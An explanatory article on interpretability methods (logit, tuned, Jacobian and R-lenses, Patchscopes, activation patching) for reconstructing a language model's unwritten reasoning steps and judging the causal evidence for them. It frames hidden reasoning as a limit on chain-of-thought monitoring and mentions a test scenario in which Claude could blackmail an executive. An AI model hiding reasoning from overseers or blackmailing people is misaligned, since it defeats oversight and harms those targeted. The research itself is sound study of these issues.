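# Reconstructing a Language Model's Hidden Reasoning Steps, and the Causal Evidence Needed to Believe the Reconstruction

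## What is a hidden chain of reasoning, and what would count as finding one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. When a question requires several steps, the model can write them out before answering, which researchers call written reasoning or chain of thought. It can also answer immediately, in which case any steps took place in the numbers the network computes between the question and the first word of the reply. A hidden chain of reasoning is a sequence of these internal steps in which the network derives one concept, uses it to derive another, and reaches the answer without putting either into text. Each concept along the way is called an intermediate.

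Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work inside, try to reconstruct these chains by translating the network's internal numbers into words and changing the numbers to see whether the answer changes. Translation alone yields a list of concepts, which in a sensible order can look much like reasoning even when the network did something else.

### What happens in one forward pass

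A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and a few special characters from a fixed vocabulary. "Dallas" may be a single token, while a rarer place name takes three or four. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, usually thousands of numbers long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the final token's list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine each token's probability of coming next. A forward pass is one run of this process, from input text to next-token prediction. To produce a longer text, the model appends the chosen token to the input and runs again.

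Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two main parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a bank of simple units called neurons). Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP processes information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). In a sentence about Dallas, an MLP at the position of "Dallas" can add facts about the city, and attention can later carry some of those facts to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. In these models, attention lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions.

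Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its result to a running vector at its position, the residual stream. If x is that vector when it enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, a standard layer computes

x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and hands x″ to the next layer. Something that layer 10 adds therefore stays available to layer 11 and to layer 25, unless a layer in between cancels it. The price of this arrangement is clutter. Halfway up the stack, the vector at one position is a sum of many contributions: the word itself, facts about it, traces of the surrounding grammar, perhaps an early guess at the answer. "Texas" and "Austin" can both sit in the same vector at the same moment, and finding them together there does not reveal whether one produced the other.

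An activation is the list of numbers the model holds at one layer and one token position during a forward pass. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, observe that activations carry rich information about the computation but are opaque to a human reader as raw numbers. Examining neurons one at a time may not help much. Lindsey and colleagues describe neurons as typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. They attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

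For that reason researchers often look for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that stands for a recognisable concept. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers, which can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. A Texas feature, for example, would be a pattern that appears when the text concerns Texas. Lindsey and colleagues admit that the notion is still fuzzy. This matters when reconstructing a chain, because the right account of the computation can depend on whether a pattern represents "the state of Texas", "something Texan" or "the next word may be Texas".

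### Depth, and why it matters now

A step that needs the result of another step has to come after it in the stack. If the MLP in layer 12 adds "Texas" at the position of "Dallas", whatever turns "Texas" into "Austin" must come later. If the only components that store state capitals are in layer 8, they have already run, and the model will fail at the two-step question even though it can answer each half separately.

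A model with N layers can perform at most 2N operations in sequence, counting one attention operation and one MLP operation per layer. A longer prompt adds positions, which allows more work in parallel, but it doesn't raise this limit because every position still receives its information from earlier operations in the stack. We can't infer much from this limit about how many reasoning steps will fit. Finding a city's state may take several layers, while a single MLP might map the city directly to its state's capital as one memorised fact.

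A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. When it writes "Texas", the next forward pass takes that word as input and processes it through every layer. A model can also reuse its layers. 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a Chinese press article, contrasts the ordinary transformer, in which data passes once through a fixed number of operations, with the looped transformer, which sends the output of a group of layers back through the same group several times. It cites a 2025 Google paper in which k layers looped L times performed nearly as well on many reasoning tasks as an ordinary model with k × L layers. The article was prompted by reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a looped design, which Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) treats as rumour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company's most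 advanced models, including Astra, have at most twice the computational depth of GPT-4, which would mean that the limit is higher but still exists.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Access to Mythos is restricted, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, so the ability is presumably in wide use already.

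This doesn't seem peculiar to one company either. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without written steps improves as perplexity falls, and that some architectural changes also help. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and the first and largest stage of training is designed to lower it. That stage produces a base model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished models built from it can do without writing anything down.

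Hidden reasoning is a practical worry for oversight because developers and safety researchers watch for trouble partly by reading what a model writes before it acts. The less of its reasoning a model writes down, the less they can catch. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent, though it calls its own measures imperfect proxies.

A newer model could score higher on problems answered without written steps because it runs longer hidden chains, has memorised more answers, or has become better at combining hints. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but an example small enough to analyse in detail shows how they differ.

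### Four routes from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. The model continues with "Austin". A person would probably reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Lindsey and colleagues ask whether the model does the same or takes a shortcut, for instance because its training data included a similar sentence and it memorised the ending. There are at least two other possibilities.

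Under the chain hypothesis, the network computes "Texas" from "Dallas", and components in higher layers combine "Texas" with "capital" to produce "Austin". "Texas" is then a true intermediate, also called the bridge entity in work on two-step factual questions, and "Dallas" affects the answer only through it. If we replaced "Texas" with "California" inside the network just before it looked up the capital, the model should output "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contains "Dallas".

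On the shortcut hypothesis, the model associates "Dallas" and "capital" directly with "Austin". This is plausible, because the three words must often occur near one another in the training text. A representation of Texas might still be active, because text about Dallas is so often about Texas, but it wouldn't contribute to the answer, so deleting it would leave the answer unchanged.

Invented numbers can illustrate the hypothesis of parallel clues. Suppose "Dallas" adds two points to everything Texan, such as Austin, Houston and San Antonio, and "capital" adds two points to every capital city, such as Austin, Sacramento and Paris. Austin gets four points and the others get two, so the model outputs "Austin". The model can reach this correct answer without having memorised the question, but it doesn't first identify the state and then use it to find the capital. The two clues could be added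 in either order or at the same time.

This account is hard to distinguish from a chain. Any method that translates activations into words would probably translate a general signal for "Texan things" as "Texas". Exchanging the Texan signal for a Californian one would also move the two points from Austin to Sacramento, and the model would say "Sacramento", as the chain hypothesis predicts. Lindsey and colleagues reason that if the answer depends on an intermediate Texas step, then replacing Texas with another state should change the output to that state's capital. This is sound, but a successful replacement doesn't show that the answer depends on such a step, because parallel clues would produce the same result.

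The fourth hypothesis is a mixture of routes. Every component adds to the same residual stream, so a two-step chain might supply most of the support for "Austin" and a memorised association the rest. The proportions could also vary by prompt, with the memorised association contributing more for a famous city than for a small town that the training text hardly mentions. Whether the model reasons in two steps would then be a matter of degree, measured by how much of the support for an answer comes from the chain. Mixtures are also hard to detect. If deleting the representation of Texas weakens "Austin" but the model still gives that answer, a second route may be supporting it, or the deletion may have missed part of the representation.

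### Six claims of rising strength

Researchers who write that they have found a model's hidden reasoning may mean any of several things, and evidence for a modest claim does not establish a more ambitious one. For the Dallas prompt, the claims are as follows.

1. The intermediate is readable. This needs a method that finds "Texas" in the activations on this prompt and does not find it on matched prompts about other states.
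2. The intermediate is used. This needs an intervention that weakens Texas during the forward pass and makes "Austin" less likely, where an equally large disturbance in an unrelated direction does not.
3. The intermediate carries the effect of the input. This needs a test in which "Oakland" replaces "Dallas" while the experimenter holds the internal Texas state fixed, and the answer stays "Austin".
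4. The intermediate precedes and causes the next step. This needs evidence that changing Texas in a lower layer changes the Austin state in a higher one, and that there is a stretch of layers where replacing Texas redirects the answer and replacing Austin does not yet do so.
5. The chain accounts for most of the behaviour. This needs a measurement, over many prompts that nobody picked for their good results, of how much of the answer survives when the chain alone is intact and how much remains when the chain is gone.
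6. No rival account fits as well. This needs a test on which the chain and its rivals predict different outcomes, with the rivals worked out as carefully as the chain.

Readability is a slightly odd first rung. A model could use an intermediate that no existing method can translate, so a failed reading does not refute the claims above it. A successful reading shows little more than that the information is present in a vector, since later layers may not use it.

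The table compares the first four claims with the four hypotheses to show where the difficulty lies. It assumes that a general Texan signal counts as "Texas", as it probably would in practice, and that one component of the mixture is a chain.

| Claim about Texas | Chain | Shortcut | Parallel clues | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is readable | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| It is used | Yes | No | Yes | In part |
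| It carries the effect of "Dallas" | Yes | No | Yes | In part |
| It precedes and causes the Austin step | Yes | No | No | In part |

Interventions on Texas can rule out a pure shortcut at the second claim. Parallel clues remain possible until the fourth claim, the first that depends on the order of events, so an experimenter who stops at the third will have a convincing demonstration that fits both parallel clues and a chain. A mixture is harder still to rule out because it passes every test to some degree. Only the size of the effects can distinguish it from a pure chain, and the fifth claim requires many prompts because a single prompt can't show how those sizes vary. Even then, a large effect favours the chain only over the alternatives someone has tested, and there may be more routes than the four listed here.

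## How can intermediate steps be read from a model's activations?

Before researchers can delete "Texas" from a forward pass or replace it with "California", they have to find it among thousands of numbers. A readout is any method that translates an activation into words or labels without changing the forward pass that produced it. Some readouts use a set of possible labels that the researcher supplies in advance. Others take labels from the model's own vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't have to guess beforehand what the model is computing, but still has to interpret the resulting list of words.

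### Trained probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and outputs a label. To build one for Texas, a researcher writes a few hundred prompts, half of which imply Texas without naming it, and records the activation h at one layer and token position for each. Training then finds weights w and a constant b that make the score w · h + b high for the Texas prompts and low for the rest. If the probe also sorts new prompts correctly, the activations at that layer contain information that distinguishes Texas from other states.

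One variant uses only averages. In the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) took the mean activation over prompts that hint at the same unspoken concept through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the mean over all the concepts. Varying the clues is important because if every Texas prompt mentioned Dallas, a detector of the word "Dallas" would look just like a detector of Texas.

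A probe can also learn the task itself. Suppose the activation represents only the city, and the researcher trains the probe on thirty cities. A probe with enough weights can memorise each city's state and output "Texas" for Dallas. The probe has then performed the step that the researcher hoped to find in the model.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, the control task. They gave each word an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A model can't have represented labels that the researchers made up afterwards, so high accuracy on the control task must come from the probe memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For the cities, we could assign each one to a random state and train a second probe to predict those assignments.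 If the second probe does as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy is poor evidence about the model. High selectivity reduces this worry, but it doesn't show that later layers use what the probe found.

Probes also have a more practical limit. Someone must define the classes in advance, as *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) points out. This is easy in the Dallas example, where we already suspect that the intermediate step is Texas, but much harder when we don't know the model's method.

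### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Every language model already contains a translator from vectors to words. After the last layer, it multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this matrix to an earlier layer l:

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

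Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if the layers after l added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes an example using Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers examined, the logit lens gave generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29, which is roughly the order we would hope for.

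The lens works well in later layers, where the residual stream is already close to its final form. It works less well in earlier layers, where the model may represent the same concept with a different direction, so applying the final decoder there can give the wrong reading.

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens (2023) corrects for this by training a translator for each layer. It multiplies the activation h_l by a matrix A_l and adds a constant bias vector b_l before the usual unembedding. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested a version that uses linear regression to choose A_l and b_l so that A_l h_l + b_l is as close as possible, on average, to the final-layer vector for the same text.

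This makes the tuned lens good at predicting what the model will say, which is a defect when looking for hidden chains. If an activation containing "Mars" usually precedes a final vector containing "red" in the training text, the regression will learn to turn "Mars" into "red", whether or not the model has computed "red" yet. Gurnee and colleagues observed this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward (on a scale where 100 is the top layer), and "Mars" sometimes ranked below the predictions of the output. In the lowest third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the bias, which is the same for every input.

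### Patchscopes

Because a language model can write sentences, Ghandeharioun and colleagues have it describe its own activations. They run the model on a source prompt, record an activation, and transform it if necessary. They then run a model on a separate target prompt up to a chosen layer, where they replace the activation at one position with the recorded one. The second run continues from that point, and its output is the readout. This procedure does not change the original forward pass.

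The target prompt determines what kind of output the patched vector produces. A prompt that lists several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word, tends to make the model name whatever the vector represents. "Tell me facts about X", with the vector in place of X, produces a description. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this approach on the last word of "Alexander the Great". As they moved up the layers, the model described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only in higher layers Alexander. On twelve factual and commonsense tasks, Patchscopes beat trained probes on six and roughly matched them on five, without any training data.

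The second run does its own computation, so its output may include information that the recorded activation did not contain. If the target prompt is "The capital of X is" and the output is "Austin", the activation may have contained only Texas, and the layers above the patch may have supplied the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the later computation can add information, but they can guarantee that the second run receives nothing from the source prompt except the patched activation.

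Patching can produce a conclusion that the model did not reach in its ordinary run. In a separate experiment, patching raised accuracy from 19.57% to 50% on two-step questions that the model tended to get wrong even though it could do each step. This is useful for fixing mistakes, but it makes patching harder to use for finding out what the model did in the ordinary run.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from a different quantity. Suppose we change the activation at "Dallas" by a tiny amount. Later layers pass the change along, and the final-layer vector shifts slightly, both at that position and at later ones. For very small changes the shift is proportional to the change, so a matrix of rates of change, the Jacobian, is enough to describe it. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices to get one for each layer:

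J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

In this formula h_l,t is the residual stream at layer l and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at position t′, which is either t or later. E is the average over positions and over a thousand prompts that resemble the model's original training text. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then decode as usual:

J-lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

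If J_l leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

Averaging over contexts is the most important step, because a Jacobian from a single prompt would mix up what the activation represents with what the model is about to do with it. On the Dallas prompt, strengthening the Texas direction would make "Austin" more likely, because the prompt asks for a capital. In other texts, it might favour "Houston", "ranch" or "Republican", and in many it would make the word "Texas" more likely somewhere later on. Averaging should shrink the effects peculiar to one context and leave the general one. Gurnee and colleagues describe the result as the concepts a model is poised to verbalise, meaning that it could put them into words if the occasion arose.

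Including later positions also helps. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" while processing "Jordan", well before the word is a sensible continuation. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, uses this example to explain why the J-lens can find facts that the logit lens misses. The reviewer notes that, in Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only a little better than the logit lens.

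The same review explains why the J-lens doesn't skip ahead as the tuned lens does. A regression captures everything that tends to come with a concept, including conclusions that later layers have yet to compute, whereas a Jacobian captures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to set off those further steps. This explanation is plausible but not proven, since the average Jacobian could still pick up some routine associations.

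On the Gemma spider prompt, *J-Space* reports that "spiders" appears at layer 21 and tops the J-lens list in layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens gives anything similar. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts: two-step facts, associations, translation, arithmetic, rhyme and misspelled words. Each prompt required an unspoken concept that the researchers knew in advance. The J-lens recovered the concepts most reliably on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and associations. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes, where the researchers took the readings at a full stop or a line break and the next token carried little information.

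The method also needs fairly few prompts. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were enough to outperform the other two lenses, and the reviewer's team used twenty-five to reproduce some of the paper's findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

### The J-space, and how small it is

For each layer l, the rows of the matrix W_U J_l are directions in activation space, one per token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a weighted sum of enough of these directions could reproduce almost any activation and would explain nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums that use only a few directions, usually no more than 25, and no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest vector in that set, and its non-J-space component is the remainder.

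They chose 25 after measuring how many directions were in use at once. They added directions to the reconstruction one at a time until the next one improved it less than a comparable random direction would. In the middle layers, the typical count levelled off at about 25.

Together those directions explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explain. Similarly, when Gurnee and colleagues isolated the vectors for individual concepts, a median of only 6 to 7% of a vector's variance lay in the J-space. Variance is not the same as information, and a small component can have a large effect on the output, as their swaps of one J-lens direction for another suggest. But treating a J-lens list as an inventory of the model's thoughts leaves out most of the activation. Some of the remainder tracks grammar and formatting, and nobody knows how much of it matters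 to reasoning.

### Missing words and neighbouring words

All these vocabulary lenses have trouble with concepts that don't fit into one token. The J-lens gave only "black" in a test scenario where Claude could blackmail an executive, and only "phot" for a question whose intermediate was photosynthesis. A reader who knows the answer can complete these fragments, which is convenient but slightly risky. On 126 questions with intermediates of one to four tokens, Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens performed much worse as the number of tokens increased.

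The template lens is a partial remedy that covers about 12,700 common words. Claude wrote passages leading up to each word. The method averages the model's activations at the end of those passages and extracts the direction that best separates them from the activations for other words. It worked about equally well for short and long words, but it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, presumably because it too learns from correlations with what comes next. Natural language autoencoders train one model to describe an activation in prose and another to rebuild the activation from that description. This removes the vocabulary limit but leaves more room for made-up details.

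The words the J-lens can display vary between models. Qwen's vocabulary has many Chinese tokens, which each carry more meaning than an English token. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the reviewer's team reports finding tokens such as 什么意思 ("what meaning") where a sentence was ambiguous. They suspect that English-centred models represent something similar, but that the J-lens can't display it because their vocabularies have no single token for it.

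Related words in the readout are a more serious problem for reconstructing a chain. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of words and read the activations at the commas. After the word "shark", the readout included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". A few animals into an 80-word list, the readout included nearly all of the list's words, even ones the model had not yet read. Gurnee and colleagues sensibly interpret this as one representation of the category, which the lens spreads over many words, rather than as the model considering eighty animals.

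If the parallel-clues hypothesis is right, the general Texan signal on the Dallas prompt might be read out as "Texas", "Houston", "Austin" and "ranch" all at once. A reader who picks out "Texas" and "Austin" and puts them in the sensible order has then built a two-step chain from one unspecific signal. The list also doesn't show how its words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could be parts of an inference or merely associated with each other, a limitation that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

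The tests above give little information about how often this happens, because they count a success whenever the expected word appears near the top of the list at any layer. With 25 layers and ten words from each, the expected word has up to 250 chances to appear. The score measures how often the lens misses a concept that should be there, but gives little indication of how many of the other words are spurious. Gurnee and colleagues found that when Claude copied an unrelated sentence with no instruction to think about a particular concept or sum, the target they were looking for almost never appeared. The main danger is therefore probably related words rather than completely unrelated ones. To catch them, we need matched prompts, where the same associations are present but the supposed step isn't needed.

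### The failure on GPT-2

The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in one independent test on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The experimenter used the small version, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the medium version, which has 355 million. The test compared how highly each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict, over 60 new prompts. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of the 23 tested in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the lenses differed by only one place, at a rank somewhere past 200. Fitting the small model's J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made no real difference.

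This is a poor test of hidden steps because it measures next-token prediction. The tuned lens is best at that, and Gurnee and colleagues found the J-lens to be the worst of the three lenses at it, even on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the J-lens's poor result here was to be expected. They count this weakness as an advantage, because a lens that shows the upcoming word is not showing the intermediate step.

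The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens one to five places further on. This result is harder to dismiss, because the task is closer to what the lens's construction should favour. On the medium model, the gap grew with distance over the first few places. The result suggests that the average Jacobian is a poor guide to GPT-2's later output, though upcoming text is not the same as an unspoken intermediate.

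GPT-2 is probably too small and too unusual to settle the general question. The logit lens works exceptionally well on it, which leaves less for a better lens to correct, and a model this small may have few two-step answers to find. *The Jacobian lens*, a web tutorial, gives an example more favourable to the J-lens, from a Qwen model of 0.8 billion parameters, about twice the size of GPT-2 medium. On a single French prompt asking for the season after summer, the J-lens ranked "season" and "summer" first or second in the middle layers, while the logit lens ranked them below 998 other tokens. A fair test on a small model would start with questions that the model answers correctly and that seem to need an intermediate step, then check whether each lens finds that step.

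The GPT-2 experiment showed that a lens can score well on rank without reading anything from the activations, because common tokens are often right. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix, the J-lens then beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top-ranked token was always one of the same nine, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

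### The R-lens and the J++ lens

In roughly the lowest third of Claude's layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Either those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or they do hold such content and the J-lens misses it. The R-lens is an attempt to find out which. Computing a Jacobian involves working backwards from the final layer, and errors can build up over the many layers in between. *R-lens* changes this backward calculation to treat certain nonlinear parts, such as the divisor in the rescaling step, as constants, and leaves the forward pass unchanged. The technique comes from *RelP*, which used it to estimate which components are responsible for a behaviour.

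The evaluation used two-step facts, translation, associations, misspellings and rhymes. At each layer it recorded whether the expected concept was among the top ten tokens, then averaged the results over layers. The R-lens beat the J-lens on every model except the smallest in each of the two architectures tested. Its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). In a second evaluation, on 30 two-step questions, the experimenters removed each lens's direction for the intermediate step and measured how much accuracy fell. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction.

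The early layers therefore seem to contain readable concepts, at least in the larger models. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens gave "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not until layer 14. Since a better lens can reveal an intermediate twelve layers earlier, the layer where it first appears depends partly on the lens, and first appearances alone are weak evidence for the order of the steps. An early "Japan" may also be just one of many things the model recalls about sushi before it reaches the part of the sentence that makes the country relevant.

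Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further refinement, the J++ lens. The original J-lens averages over all positions equally, including some with very noisy gradients. The J++ lens groups similar activations at each layer, computes a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that produce poor readouts. It also adopts the R-lens's backward calculation and filters out spurious tokens afterwards. In their evaluations, which they present as preliminary work, it found the model's intermediate variables more reliably than either predecessor. Discarding poor readouts tends to produce more legible ones, so it would be good to know how the J++ lens behaves on prompts with no intermediate variable to find.

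### Present is not the same as used

Later layers may not use the information that a readout decodes. This is true even for the J-lens, which is derived from causal effects, because its matrix averages those effects over a thousand other texts, and the effects in the current prompt may differ.

Gurnee and colleagues found that a concept can appear in the J-lens whether or not the model's output depends on it. They gave Claude a Spanish passage and asked it either to name a famous author who wrote in that language or to continue the text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in both tasks. When they replaced the Spanish direction with the French one, Claude's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

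In the opposite case, Claude continued text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right column, so it must have kept some track of their length. No numbers appeared in the J-lens during this task, but they did appear when Claude was asked how many characters a line contained.

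## What does changing one internal state show?

The swap that made Claude name Victor Hugo but left it writing in Spanish was part of a larger experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. Claude had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changed language partway through. The language's name could be read from Claude's internal state about equally well in all four tasks. The researchers then swapped the direction for the true language with the direction for another language at the question's tokens.

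When Spanish was swapped for French in Claude's internal state, Claude named the language as French. It also answered related questions as if the language were French, giving "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello" and "Franc" instead of "Peseta" as the currency before the euro. Both kinds of answer followed the swap on almost every trial. The swap had little effect on the other two tasks. For example, Claude still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

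Claude could hardly write fluent Spanish without representing Spanish somewhere. The swap changed one pair of directions at the question's tokens, and the continuation stayed the same. This shows only that the continuation did not depend on those directions at those tokens.

In the line-length experiment, where no numbers were readable while Claude wrapped its text, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the J-lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for the corresponding numbers in the sixties. On one passage, Claude's answer for the line length changed from 46 to 65, where an exact swap would give 66. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from F to S. But when Claude continued the text, it broke the lines where it had before, so it was presumably tracking their length in some other form. The results were similar across eleven passages.

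### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

The standard way to test whether a state is used is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one forward pass with one taken from another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. For the Dallas question they would be:

1. The clean run uses the prompt with "Dallas", and the experimenter stores its activations.
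2. The corrupted run uses the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and the model should now answer "Sacramento".
3. The patched run repeats the "Oakland" prompt, but the experimenter replaces one activation with its stored value from the clean run.

If the patched run answers "Austin", the replaced activation carried something that matters for the answer. To measure partial effects, researchers usually compare logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The logit difference, LD, is the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento". The normalised effect of the patch is

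effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The patch recovers 4.5 of the 6 points between the corrupted and clean runs, so its effect is 4.5/6 = 0.75. The effect is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean logit difference.

A score of 0.75 doesn't mean that three quarters of the reasoning happens in the patched component. The effects of separate patches need not add up to 1, and a high score can be trivial. Patching the whole residual stream at the last token after the last layer always scores exactly 1, because that vector already determines the answer. More generally, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that a restored activation includes the results of every clean computation that fed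 into it. A high score may therefore reflect computation several layers earlier.

Patching can also detect only what differs between the two prompts. Any part of the network that represents the request for a capital does the same job for Dallas and Oakland, so patching between those prompts won't find it, even if it is essential. To find it, we would need a different corrupted prompt, perhaps one that asks for the state's governor.

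### Sufficient, necessary, or neither

We can also run the procedure in reverse, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the answer breaks. Researchers call this noising. Denoising is the original procedure, which restores a clean activation in the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to bring the answer back, while noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it. A state is sufficient only in combination with the rest of the corrupted run, which still supplies the grammar and everything else the two prompts have in common.

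Restoring a state and corrupting it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters. Suppose the model needs both an internal "Texas" and an internal "capital" to produce "Austin", and the corrupted prompt changes both. In this AND arrangement, restoring Texas alone does not bring "Austin" back because "capital" is still missing, but corrupting Texas alone stops the model from producing it. Now suppose that a chain through Texas and a memorised association can each produce "Austin" alone, and the corrupted prompt disables both. In this OR arrangement, restoring Texas brings "Austin" back, but corrupting Texas alone does not change the answer because the association still produces it.

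With idealised logit differences of 4 for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, the results are:

| Arrangement | Clean run | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, Texas restored | Clean run, Texas corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| OR | 4 | −2 | 4 | 4 |

An experimenter who only restores states would miss Texas in the AND arrangement, and one who only corrupts them would miss it in the OR arrangement. The second mistake is especially likely for a mixture of routes, where a shortcut can make a real chain look irrelevant.

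Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact expression for the gap. The loss from corrupting a state equals the gain from restoring it plus an interaction term:

interaction = LD_clean − LD_restored − LD_one corrupted + LD_corrupted

Here LD_restored and LD_one corrupted are the last two columns of the table. In the OR arrangement, the interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 − 2 = −6, which cancels the gain of 6 from restoring Texas, so corrupting Texas causes no loss. In the AND arrangement, it is 4 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 6, and the whole loss from corrupting Texas comes from the interaction. Doing both experiments therefore reveals more than doing either one more carefully. If Texas were the only route from "Dallas" to "Austin" and the prompts differed only in the city, restoring Texas should recover the answer and corrupting Texas should remove it.

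### Direct and indirect effects

A state can influence the answer directly or by changing other states on the way. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) illustrates this with three nodes, where A affects B both directly and through C. If we change A and let everything respond, the change in B is the total effect. If we change only the value that B receives from A and keep C at its ordinary value, the change in B is the direct effect. The indirect effect goes through C.

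McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the same quantities for networks. Let Y(z, m) be the output when the component of interest has value z and everything between it and the output has the values m. If an intervention changes z to z′, and the later states would respond by changing from m to m′, then

total effect = Y(z′, m′) − Y(z, m)

direct effect = Y(z′, m) − Y(z, m)

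indirect effect = Y(z, m′) − Y(z, m)

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total only when the two influences don't interact.

These distinctions matter for hidden chains because an intermediate step is supposed to affect the answer through later steps. McGrath and colleagues point out that only components at the final token position can directly affect the next-token prediction, since attention must first carry information from other positions to that one. An internal state representing Texas at the position of "Dallas" therefore has no direct effect on "Austin", even if the answer depends on it completely. Ranking components by their direct effects would put it at the bottom.

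We can also test whether an effect depends on an indirect route by blocking that route. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split their representation of each concept into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately at equal strength. Swapping the J-space component put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. They then swapped the remainder again while holding the relevant J-space values at their original levels at every layer and position. The effect of this swap fell to zero, which suggests that it had depended on later layers putting the new concept back into the J-space.

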